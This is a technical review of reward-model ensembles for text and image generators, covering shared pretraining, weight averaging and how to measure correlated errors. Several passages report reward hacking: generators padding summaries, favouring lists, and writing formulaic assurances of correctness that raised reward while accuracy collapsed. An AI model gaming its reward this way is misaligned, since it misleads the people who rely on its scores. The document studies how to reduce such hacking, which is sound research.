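After training on the assistant task, about 50% of the generator's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Three of the ensemble's five members caused a similar rise when used alone as the reward model. The other two did not, but including them in the average did not prevent the rise. An ensemble can therefore fail even if some of its members do not fully share the failure.

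On Reddit posts, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they copied from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and reinforcement learning increased both far beyond anything in the preference data.

News summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models for this task were trained only to score whether a statement follows from a text, and a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so every ensemble member rewarded saying less. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, and whether their members shared pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models led the generator to the same simple strategy.

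Preference data can explain why the members favoured length and copying, but not why they favoured lists, which were as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. The members may have learned to favour lists from the kind of text they were pretrained on, or the preference may come from the way such networks generalise. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all five pretrained versions had the same architecture and used text from the same collection.

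Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to members extrapolating in similar ways. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the generator's outputs far from that data, where all members may be wrong in the same way.

A simplified example shows why a penalty for disagreement may not help. Suppose five members have learned from the same data that longer summaries are slightly better, and they add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every ten extra words. This is a reasonable approximation within the range of lengths in the training data, but all five scores keep rising when the generator writes summaries far longer than anyone wants. For every ten extra words, the mean score rises by 1.0 and the standard deviation,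 used here to measure disagreement, rises by 0.14. The mean minus one standard deviation therefore rises by 0.86, and the minimum rises by 0.8, so the generator gets a higher reward for writing more under all three rules.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one, so researchers looked for substitutes that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared network, which reduced reward hacking compared with a single output. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights into a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member.

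Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that performs badly. Swapping two units in a network, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so two networks trained from scratch can compute nearly the same thing with their units in different places. Averaging their weights would then mix unrelated units. Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with their units in the same places, and fine-tuning usually changes their weights only slightly. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that mixing the weights of two such reward models in any proportion gave a model at least as accurate as the average of their separate accuracies, weighted in the same proportion. They note that this property, known as linear mode connectivity, does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even with identical random starting weights.

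Weight averaging therefore rules out the source of diversity that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. Members must differ enough to be worth averaging, but their weights must be close enough for the average to work. Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the training data, the learning rate and the dropout rate, and started members from different points along one earlier fine-tuning run.

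*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) later showed that independently trained networks without a common start can also be averaged if they are wide enough and the developer rescales the merged network's output. But each weight still needs a counterpart in the other network, so this method cannot merge a CLIP-based reward model with a BLIP-based one.

Ramé and colleagues also worked out which errors their method suppresses, using a simplified two-layer network. If a training run learns a particular feature with probability p, averaging the scores of many members gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging the members' network weights instead makes it proportional to p², because the feature has to be present in both layers. A feature that one run in five learns therefore has a relative weight of 0.2 in an ordinary ensemble and 0.04 after weight averaging, while a feature that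 every run learns has a weight of 1 in both cases.

Weight averaging is useful against independent errors. When Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble. They argue that features common to all runs are most likely to hold up on new data. However, runs trained on the same preference data will probably all learn to favour longer summaries, and weight averaging then preserves this bias in full while removing many of the differences between members.

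Weight averaging improved results but did not eliminate reward hacking. In a summarisation task, a generator trained against a weight-averaged model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the preference data, so these comparisons could not reveal that model's biases. Ramé and colleagues also measured quality with a larger, separately pretrained reward model. By that measure, quality rose and later collapsed, and averaging more members delayed the collapse. They compared their method only with ordinary ensembles of two members, because larger ones needed too many computing resources.

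### More varied members in 2026

T5 models that differ only in their random seed still have much in common. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried evaluators from different developers. They trained the language model Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator assigned to "yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct, and it did not use the known correct answers.

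At first, the generator evaluated itself. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and full of assurances that the answer had to be correct. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the generator's own evaluation with those of three other models with fixed weights, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The generator had learned similar templates that most of the evaluators accepted.

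This happened even though averaging logarithms gives a single low score a lot of influence. If three evaluators put the probability that the answer is correct at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 0.31. The late collapse therefore suggests that few evaluators gave the wrong answers a very low probability of being correct. However, one of the four was the generator and the others were general language models, so a panel of dedicated reward models might behave differently.

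A small amount of outside information worked better than the additional evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts returned to self-evaluation but put the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. For images, the outside information would have to come from new human judgements.

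Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

Research on ensembles with a shared backbone has continued. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained several copies of a reward model's layers to specialise, then merged them into one network. In reinforcement learning, the versions that used four or six specialised copies at a time generally achieved higher quality than an ensemble of four models with different seeds or a weight average of three, though quality still declined after its peak. Fu and Xue measured quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so their comparison would probably miss a bias in that data.

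*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly averaging reward models from separate training runs reduces reward hacking. As more runs are added, the average approaches the training procedure's expected result, which includes any bias in the preference data that all the runs share.

### What carries over to images

Many image ensembles resemble Eisenstein and colleagues' weaker ensembles in that their CLIP-based members often start from the same pretrained weights. If the text results carry over to images, these members will share more errors than separately pretrained members would. Averaging them should still help somewhat, as it did in every row of the table.

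Merging the weights of models from one family seems unlikely to correct the backbone's weaknesses in visual understanding. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) merged an image reward model with the vision-language model it came from, in various proportions. Intermediate mixtures predicted human preferences better than a straight line between the two models' accuracies would suggest, but visual understanding did not improve.

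The image reward models in an ensemble differ more in their preference data than the text models did. Coste, Eisenstein, Ramé and their colleagues trained all members of an ensemble on the same comparisons, and Gleave and Irving only drew different samples from one dataset. PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on the choices of different groups of people. The text experiments cannot show how much this helps, because none of them varied the source of the preferences.

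Training members on different preference data would probably help with some flaws but not others. The doubled summaries came from a slight preference in one dataset, and a member trained on other people's choices might have counteracted it. If annotators everywhere share a preference, as they may for vivid colour, another dataset will teach the same bias. Nothing in the preference data favoured the lists, so a developer cannot find every such problem by searching that data.

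Language-model ensembles failed most clearly in reinforcement learning, which moved the generator much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling did. An image ensemble that works well for choosing the best of 64 pictures may therefore still fail as a training reward.

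## Tracing what the members have in common

The language-model experiments suggest checking whether the members of an image ensemble share their pretraining and whether they learned from similar human choices. Developers usually download finished image reward models, so they can't control either factor, but they can look up most of this information before scoring any images.

### How to list a member's ancestry

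A developer can trace the members in four steps:

1. Write down each member's backbone, exact checkpoint (the file of trained weights from which fine-tuning started) and pretraining data. The name of an architecture is not enough, because two groups can train the same design on different data.
2. Write down where the prompts came from, which generators made the pictures, who judged them under what instructions, and which loss turned the choices into scores.
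3. Do the same for any other model that shaped the data, such as a scorer that filtered the pictures.
4. Compare the members in pairs and note everything they share, keeping stated facts apart from guesses.

The best source on a reward model is the paper that introduced it, since later descriptions can be wrong. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes HPSv3 as based on Qwen2.5-VL, but the paper that introduced the model, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), reports using the older Qwen2-VL. Original papers also contain mistakes. The abstract of the HPSv2 paper mentions 433,760 pairs of images, but the paper's dataset description shows that this is the number of single images.

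The number of choices in a dataset can also overstate how much information it contains. For each of 107,515 prompts in HPSv2's training data, Wu and colleagues had one annotator rank four pictures. Each ranking counts as six pairwise choices, so these rankings account for 645,090 of the dataset's 798,090 choices. Six choices taken from one person's ranking carry less information than six choices made by different people.

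The tables below cover the five scorers introduced earlier and two later ones. MPS, from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), can score a picture for aesthetics, detail, prompt match or overall quality by masking the prompt words that are irrelevant to the chosen criterion. HPSv3 succeeds HPSv2, and three researchers worked on both.

OpenCLIP, which appears in the first table, is an open-source project that trains CLIP models. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are image encoders of increasing size, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

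| Reward model | Starting network | Pretraining data | Training on human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 in the original paper, but any CLIP works | OpenAI's 400 million web pairs for the original | None |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L | OpenAI's 400 million web pairs | Predicting numerical ratings |
| PickScore | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, checkpoint not named | Probably LAION-2B | Bradley-Terry, with ties |
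| HPSv2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | Bradley-Terry |
| ImageReward | BLIP with a ViT-L picture encoder | 129 million pictures with texts, mostly from LAION | Bradley-Terry |
| MPS | CLIP | Web pictures with texts | Bradley-Terry, for each criterion |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | The Qwen team's own mixture | Bradley-Terry with uncertain scores |

Five of the seven learn from pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula or a close variant, so the loss adds little variety. HPSv3 departs furthest from the formula, predicting a normal distribution of scores for each picture instead of a single number. Its loss averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both pictures' distributions. This reduces the influence of unreliable labels, but it can't correct a taste that the annotators share.

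The second table covers the six models trained on human judgements.

| Reward model | Human judgements | Prompts | Pictures | Who judged, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Ratings from the AVA and Simulacra datasets | Not used by the model | Photographs (AVA) and generated pictures (Simulacra) | People rated single pictures |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic: 583,747 training comparisons | 37,523, written by users of the web app | Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL variants and a fine-tuned 1.5 | 4,375 users chose what they liked |
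| HPSv2 | HPDv2: 798,090 choices | DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, and COCO captions | In training: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL-E 2, CogView2 and photographs | 50 paid annotators and 7 checkers, told to put picture quality before prompt match |
| ImageReward | ImageRewardDB: 136,892 comparisons | 8,878 from DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion pictures from DiffusionDB | Paid annotators, told to put fidelity and harmlessness before prompt match in most cases |
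| MPS | MHP: 918,315 choices | Written by users and by models | Several types of generator | Annotators judged four criteria |
| HPSv3 | HPDv3: 1.17 million comparisons | HPDv2 prompts, captions of photographs, and Midjourney users' prompts | 16 generators, and photographs | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users' own choices |

### Same architecture or same weights?

ReNO (Eyring et al.) improved images from several generators with a combination of HPSv2, PickScore, CLIPScore and ImageReward. HPSv2 and PickScore both use a CLIP ViT-H/14. CLIPScore works with any version of CLIP, so the developer has to check which one the code loads. If it loads a ViT-H/14, three of the four members have the same architecture.

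HPSv2 and PickScore probably also started from the same weights. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned HPSv2 from the ViT-H/14 that OpenCLIP pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web pictures with English texts. Kirstain and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 to make PickScore, but they do not name the checkpoint. If CLIPScore runs on the LAION-2B checkpoint, it uses the original network that was fine-tuned into HPSv2 and probably PickScore.

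A developer can determine whether two models started from the same checkpoint by comparing their weights. Wu and colleagues trained only the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the last 11 of the text encoder's 24, so the earlier layers should still match the starting checkpoint exactly. PickScore's weights may all have changed, but only slightly, because its fine-tuning took 4,000 steps at a low learning rate and finished in under an hour. Weights from a separate pretraining run would not resemble the checkpoint's in this way.

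Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests how much fine-tuning relies on what CLIP already encodes. Plain CLIP ViT-H/14 correctly predicted 65.1% of the choices in the HPDv2 test set. Fine-tuning raised this to 78.4% with all the image encoder's layers frozen, and to 83.3% with 20 of them trained. Nearly three quarters of the larger gain was therefore possible without changing those layers. If CLIP's image embedding leaves out a detail, training only the text side can't restore it.

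Some limits come from the architecture and would remain even if the members' weights were unrelated. HPSv2's encoder takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a picture 1,024 pixels wide to this size reduces a hand 50 pixels wide to 11 pixels, less than the width of one patch. The text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), while the prompts in Ban and colleagues' benchmark average about 430 words. The usual software cuts off text beyond the limit, so instructions late in such a prompt would have no effect on any of the three CLIP-based scores.

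ImageReward is less closely related to the other members, but its BLIP backbone also learned from LAION data. The BLIP paper by Li and colleagues lists 129 million pretraining images, of which 115 million came from LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-2B. LAION drew both collections from the same web archive, so many of BLIP's images probably also appear in LAION-2B, though they could make up at most about a twentieth of it. LAION also used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text didn't seem to match, so both collections lack the pairs that CLIP wrongly scored as poor matches.

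Changing the backbone from BLIP to CLIP lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 63.0% when Xu and colleagues trained both versions of their reward model on the same preference data. These figures cannot show whether the two versions were wrong about the same pictures.

### Where the preferences come from

DiffusionDB, a public database of prompts and pictures from Stable Diffusion users, links ImageReward to HPSv2. All of ImageReward's prompts and pictures came from it, as did about three quarters of HPSv2's training prompts. The rest of HPSv2's prompts are captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. Few of the prompts are likely to be identical. If both sets of DiffusionDB prompts had been drawn at random from the roughly 1.8 million available, they would have only about 390 in common, or 4% of ImageReward's.

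The two datasets are more alike in the kinds of pictures users requested. Wu and colleagues found that 28.5% of DiffusionDB prompts contain "artstation", the name of a digital art website, and about 15% name the artist Greg Rutkowski. They had ChatGPT remove most such words before generating pictures, which should make this style less dominant in HPSv2's data than in ImageReward's. But the rewritten prompts still describe what Stable Diffusion's early users wanted to see.

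PickScore's prompts do not come from DiffusionDB, but all of its pictures, like all of ImageReward's and about half of HPSv2's, came from versions of Stable Diffusion or models fine-tuned from it. This shared source matters because a reward model can learn only from differences between the pictures being compared. If both pictures have badly drawn hands, the annotator has to choose on other grounds, such as colour, and the model learns about colour instead.

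A reward model can still learn about gross errors from old pictures. Xu and colleagues' annotators found distorted or missing body parts in about 21% of pictures, averaged over prompt categories, so many comparisons probably paired a well-formed body with a flawed one. A model is less likely to learn from these datasets about subtle flaws that became noticeable only after generators stopped making the gross ones. To judge those flaws, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward would then all have to extrapolate from pictures of the same era.

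The LAION aesthetic predictor also influenced these datasets, because Stable Diffusion's developers used it to filter their training data. Its scores therefore helped determine what the generators produced, and so which images annotators could choose from. Ma and colleagues later used an aesthetic predictor, presumably the same one, to select photographs for HPSv3's data, keeping the top-scoring 10% in each category (57,759 in total) as examples of high quality. Annotators could still prefer another picture to one of these photographs, but they never saw those that scored below the cutoff.

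Different annotators can make similar choices when they are given similar instructions. Wu and colleagues told the HPSv2 annotators to prefer a more attractive and realistic picture even if the other matched the prompt better. In their example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a well-drawn cat with elf ears ranks above a blurred, malformed cat. Xu and colleagues also told the ImageReward annotators to put fidelity before prompt match in most cases, though a clearly better match could outweigh a slight loss of fidelity. An ensemble of the two models may therefore overrate attractive pictures that leave out part of the prompt, at least for users who care more about the prompt than the annotators were told to.

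Both groups of annotators also worked with machine translations of English prompts. A badly translated phrase could lead to the same mistaken choice in both datasets. Pick-a-Pic avoids this problem because its users wrote the prompts themselves.

Later datasets reuse earlier ones. HPDv3, which Ma and colleagues built for HPSv3, keeps 103,700 prompts from HPDv2 and adds images from newer generators. HPSv3 therefore shares some prompts with HPSv2, including those from DiffusionDB, although their backbones differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) still used the first version of Pick-a-Pic, from 2023, to fit reward models to the choices of 631 individual users.

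The next table lists what each pair in the four-member ensemble shares, assuming that CLIPScore runs on OpenCLIP's LAION-2B checkpoint.

| Pair | Shared ancestry |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 and CLIPScore | Architecture and starting weights |
| PickScore and CLIPScore | Architecture, probably starting weights |
| HPSv2 and PickScore | Architecture, probably starting weights, Stable Diffusion pictures |
| HPSv2 and ImageReward | DiffusionDB prompts, Stable Diffusion pictures, similar instructions, probably some pretraining pictures |
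| PickScore and ImageReward | Stable Diffusion pictures, probably some pretraining pictures |
| CLIPScore and ImageReward | Probably some pretraining pictures |

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the three CLIP-based members made identical errors, ImageReward's errors were unrelated to theirs, and all four had the same error variance. The average error correlation over the six pairs would be 0.5, and a plain average would have an effective number of 1.6. Giving ImageReward half the total weight would raise this to 2. The table can't show how close the real ensemble is to this case.

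### Why ancestry does not measure shared error

HPSv2 and PickScore probably share their starting weights, yet they can affect a generator differently when used to train it. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen et al., 2026) studied generators that fill in missing parts of pictures. The generator made 16 candidates for each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the generator was trained to favour the best over the worst. GPT-4 then rated the generator's pictures for brightness, composition and colour. With a generator called BrushNet, the colour rating was 81.3 after training on HPSv2's selections and 70.6 after training on PickScore's. With FLUX.1 Fill, whose pictures are plainer, the colour ratings were much closer, at 71.0 and 69.8.

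Yuan and colleagues traced the difference to the preference data by having GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each dataset. In HPDv2, the winning pictures scored 4.1 points higher for colour than the losing ones, while in Pick-a-Pic they scored 0.2 points lower. This fits HPSv2's tendency to reward vivid colour and suggests that not all preference data produce that tendency.

The evidence that PickScore rewards muted pictures is weaker. The Pick-a-Pic figures look more like indifference to colour than a preference for muted pictures. Yuan and colleagues also do not report colour ratings from before training, so the pictures may have ended up less vivid with PickScore than with HPSv2 without becoming duller than they were at the start.

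Different backbones do not guarantee different errors either. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a weighted sum of PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward-2.0, a vision-language model that scores images. With a Gemini model as judge, the trained generator won only 38.2% of comparisons with the original. They attribute this to an aesthetic bias that all four reward models share. But generators trained on HPSv3 or ImageReward alone won only about 33%, compared with 52.2% for PickScore alone, so those two members could have lowered the ensemble's win rate even if all four do not share a bias.

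Developers have reason to expect shared errors from models with a shared ancestor, and knowing the ancestor helps them choose which pictures to test, such as vivid ones for HPSv2. They still need human judgements of the same pictures to measure how correlated the errors are.

### Newer reward models and Qwen

Replacing CLIP-based members with vision-language models can give an ensemble a new shared backbone, because many newer reward models use Alibaba's Qwen family. HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, and UnifiedReward-2.0 is available in Qwen-based versions. Ban and colleagues built a reward in which Qwen3.5-27B examines the image and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the prompt. In their test, Qwen agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of answers, compared with 93.0% for a Gemini model. They chose Qwen because it was easier to run at the scale that training requires, and other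 developers may choose it for the same reason.

Qwen models also serve as evaluators. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, used Qwen3-VL alongside GPT-4 to compare finished generators. If a developer combines HPSv3 with a Qwen-based checklist and then checks the result with another Qwen model, that reference may share the ensemble members' errors. Qwen versions differ, so the ancestry list should name the exact version used in each role.

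Qwen2-VL is also linked to CLIP, because the Qwen team started its image encoder from a CLIP-style network that Apple had trained. Apple's network learned by matching images with text, as did the OpenCLIP model behind HPSv2, though the two are different networks. HPSv3 may therefore have inherited some of the weaknesses that this kind of training leaves in CLIP, unless Qwen's later training corrected them.

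## Measuring whether members are wrong about the same pictures

Two members' scores can correlate strongly whether or not their errors do. A developer who wants to know how far the members' errors overlap therefore can't skip human labelling and just check how closely their scores correlate on a few thousand pictures.

### Why correlated scores prove little

Good reward models agree largely because they all track quality. Suppose that quality has a variance of 4 among the pictures for a prompt, and each of two members makes errors with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the scores have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8, and averaging them halves the error variance. Now suppose that quality has a variance of only 0.25, and the errors still have a variance of 1 but have a correlation of 0.75. The score correlation is (0.25 + 0.75)/1.25, again 0.8, but averaging removes only an eighth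 of the error variance.

Counting how often two members prefer the same picture has the same weakness. On the test set of Wu and colleagues, HPSv2 was right about 83.3% of pairs and PickScore about 79.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 66.5% of pairs and both wrong on 3.4%, so they would agree on about 70%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this, called error consistency:

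error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The measure is 0 when two members' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when the members are always right or wrong together. If HPSv2 and PickScore agreed on 85% of pairs, it would be about 0.5. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to questions with several wrong answers, but the original version is enough for a choice between two pictures. The expected agreement depends on each member's accuracy, so the calculation still needs human labels.

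### Counting joint mistakes

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Generate pairs of pictures with the generator and the kinds of prompts the ensemble will be used for, and ask several people to choose the better picture in each pair.
2. Score both pictures with every member. Record a 1 if the member gives the higher score to the picture people rejected, and a 0 otherwise.
3. For every two members, count the pairs on which both were wrong. For the whole ensemble, count the pairs on which no member was wrong, one was wrong, and so on up to all of them.
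4. Multiply the members' error rates to find how many joint mistakes to expect by chance, and compare.
5. Calculate the correlation between each two members' mistakes. Its average over all pairs of members takes the place of ρ in the earlier formula for the effective number of members.

If members A and B are wrong on fractions p_A and p_B of the pairs, and both are wrong on a fraction p_AB, the correlation is

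φ = (p_AB − p_A·p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B))

Existing test sets are a poor substitute for the first step. On the older HPDv2 test set, HPSv3 was only about two percentage points more accurate than HPSv2 (85.4% against 83.3%), but Ma and colleagues report a margin of 19.3% on a set with pictures from newer generators. A count of joint failures on old pictures could be just as misleading about new ones.

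*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) follows much the same procedure for language models and refines the fourth step. Some items are hard for every model, so even models with no particular bias in common make joint mistakes. Kohli therefore sorted the items into three groups by how much human annotators disagreed about them, and shuffled each model's mistakes among the items within a group. Shuffling keeps every model's error rate in each group but breaks any other link between the models. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06 after shuffling, so this measure of difficulty explained little of the original correlation. A developer should still report the unshuffled count, because a joint mistake does the same damage whatever caused it.

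### A worked example

Suppose three members are each right on 70% of 1,000 pairs. The table gives three ways their mistakes could overlap. In the first, the mistakes are independent. In the second, all three are wrong on the same 150 pairs, and each makes another 150 mistakes independently among the remaining 850.

| | Independent mistakes | 150 shared failures | Same correlation, different overlap |
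|---|---|---|---|
| No member wrong | 343 | 475 | 575 |
| One wrong | 441 | 305 | 5 |
| Two wrong | 189 | 65 | 365 |
| All three wrong | 27 | 155 | 55 |
| Majority right | 784 | 780 | 580 |
| Correlation between two members' mistakes | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Effective number of members | 3.00 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Accuracy alone barely distinguishes the first two columns. In both, every member is right on 70% of pairs and the majority on about 78%, but the number of pairs that all three members get wrong rises from 27 to 155. The majority's accuracy barely changes because this rise is offset by a drop in the number of pairs that exactly two members get wrong, which the majority also gets wrong.

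The difference appears when the developer adds members. With nine members of the same accuracy, the majority would be right on 90.1% of pairs if mistakes were independent. If the new members also failed on the 150 shared pairs, the majority would be right on only 84.0%, and adding more such members could never raise that above 85%. Averaging scores doesn't remove this limit, because an average with positive weights scores the worse picture higher whenever every member does. Shared mistakes also make unanimous agreement less reliable. When all three members agree, they are wrong 7% of the time in the first column and 25% in the second.

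Optimisation makes the shared failures more common than in the sample, because averaging the members' scores does not remove the reward for them. Suppose one picture in 100 has a feature that every member overrates. There is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 candidates has it, and that candidate will be chosen if the members overrate it strongly enough. If the 150 shared failures have a common cause, such as vivid colour, reinforcement learning can teach the generator to put it in every picture. The 27 failures in the first column are coincidences, so they have no such pattern for the generator to learn.

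The third column shows why the correlation can't replace counting how often all members fail together. The error rates and the number of mistakes shared by any two members are the same as in the second column, but all three members fail on only 55 pairs. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more members, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail at once. In this column the majority is right on only 58% of pairs, because two members are so often wrong together.

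Hossain and colleagues found that when mistakes are concentrated in a few members, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Shared mistakes therefore also need to be counted within groups of members. In an ensemble of three CLIP-based members and ImageReward, this means counting how often the three CLIP-based members fail together, since they can outweigh ImageReward.

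A low count of pairs that every member gets wrong can also be misleading. A member that chooses at random would get about half of the 155 pairs right, so adding it would cut the count to about 77 without making the ensemble any better.

### How often language models fail together

The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Two models choosing wrong answers at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

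This measure doesn't work for pairs of pictures, because two members that are both wrong must have chosen the same picture. Kim and colleagues' third test is easier to adapt. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, subtracted human ratings from each model's ratings, and measured how strongly the differences correlated between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from noise in the human ratings.

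A developer can do the same with pictures by using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert each member's score difference into a probability that one picture is preferred, then subtracting the share of people who chose that picture. Unlike the joint-mistake table, the result distinguishes a member that scores the worse picture slightly higher from one that scores it much higher.

Kohli tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their effective number was 2.18. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for independent models of the same accuracy. In another test, the models chose the better of two answers, which is closer to an image ensemble's task. The effective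 number was still only 1.99, and the majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model.

Common origins explained only part of the overlap. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and a shared company by about 7. But more accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their architectures and companies differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, so a list of shared origins would not have revealed this overlap.

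Other studies also found that models from different families or developers make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. The three most accurate judges in Hossain and colleagues' study came from three different companies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent.

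Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%. Its prediction was accurate for two models but underestimated the rate by more as the pool grew. On a set of 79 science questions, every model got the same 10 wrong when they had to write their own answers, but no question defeated all of them in multiple-choice form. Two-way choices between pictures may hide shared weaknesses in a similar way, since a member that can't tell the pictures apart is still right half the time.

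Chen's data also suggest caution with the effective number, because it depends on which correlation is used. The correlation between the models' right-or-wrong records was 0.53, which gives an effective number of 1.54 for an ensemble of four. When Chen assumed that each mistake came from a continuous quantity crossing a threshold, the correlation between those underlying quantities was 0.78, which gives 1.20. A developer who wants to predict how much averaging will reduce errors in the scores should therefore calculate the correlation from score differences where possible.

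### The missing measurement for image reward models

No published study appears to report how often image reward models are wrong about the same pairs of pictures, so the case against ensembles of CLIP- and BLIP-based models lacks its most direct evidence. Researchers usually compare each model separately with human judgement. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), for example, correlates one metric at a time with human ratings.

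Accuracy figures alone put only loose limits on how often the models are wrong about the same pairs. On Wu and colleagues' test set, HPSv2 was wrong on 16.7% of pairs, PickScore on 20.2% and ImageReward on 26.0%. All three could have failed together on anywhere from none of the pairs to 16.7% of them. If their mistakes were independent, they would all fail together on about 0.9%. The real figure could be calculated from the scores behind the published accuracies.

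The indirect evidence is mixed. *MIBE* (2026) tested 12 metrics, including PickScore, ImageReward and an updated HPSv2, on pictures of several interacting subjects. On pictures from generators excluded from the training data, the best of the 12 agreed with 63.6% of human judgements and an evaluator built for the task agreed with 84.7%, so noisy labels can't explain most of the metrics' mistakes. But three ensemble members could each misjudge more than a third of the pairs and still be wrong about mostly different ones.

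In an earlier paper, Yuan and colleagues also trained generators on pictures selected by different reward models. The generator trained on HPSv2's selections beat most others when public reward models scored the results, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that HPSv2 shares biases with many of those models. Real improvement in the pictures could also have raised the scores. An ensemble's selections ranked first or second in three of four evaluations by GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which they say weakened the individual models' biases. Averaging could do so only if the biases partly differed.

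### Noise in the human labels

Noise in the human labels looks like shared error here too, and when members' answers are recorded as right or wrong, the distortion is largest for accurate members. If two members are independently right with probability a, and a fraction f of labels is wrong at random, the covariance between their recorded mistakes is f(1 − f)(2a − 1)² instead of zero.

Wrong labels can make independent mistakes look shared. Suppose three members each make independent mistakes on 10% of 1,000 pairs. All three would fail together on about one pair. If 12% of the labels were wrong, the rate estimated earlier for single votes on the HPSv2 test set, they would appear to fail together on about 88 pairs, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.43. For members that are right on only 70% of pairs, the same label noise would give a correlation of 0.07. This helps explain why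 flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed Hossain and colleagues' result, since their ten judges were right only about 63% of the time. Wrong answer keys could also explain some of the greater overlap in errors among more accurate language models.

The simplest remedy is to ask more people about each pair. If annotators err independently and each is wrong 12% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 1.4% of the time. If each is wrong 22% of the time, the estimate for ImageReward's test set, the majority is wrong 7.4% of the time. Careful annotators may help too. The researchers who built ImageReward agreed with each other on 71.2% of pairs, compared with 65.3% for their hired annotators. Xu and colleagues give wide margins for both figures, however.

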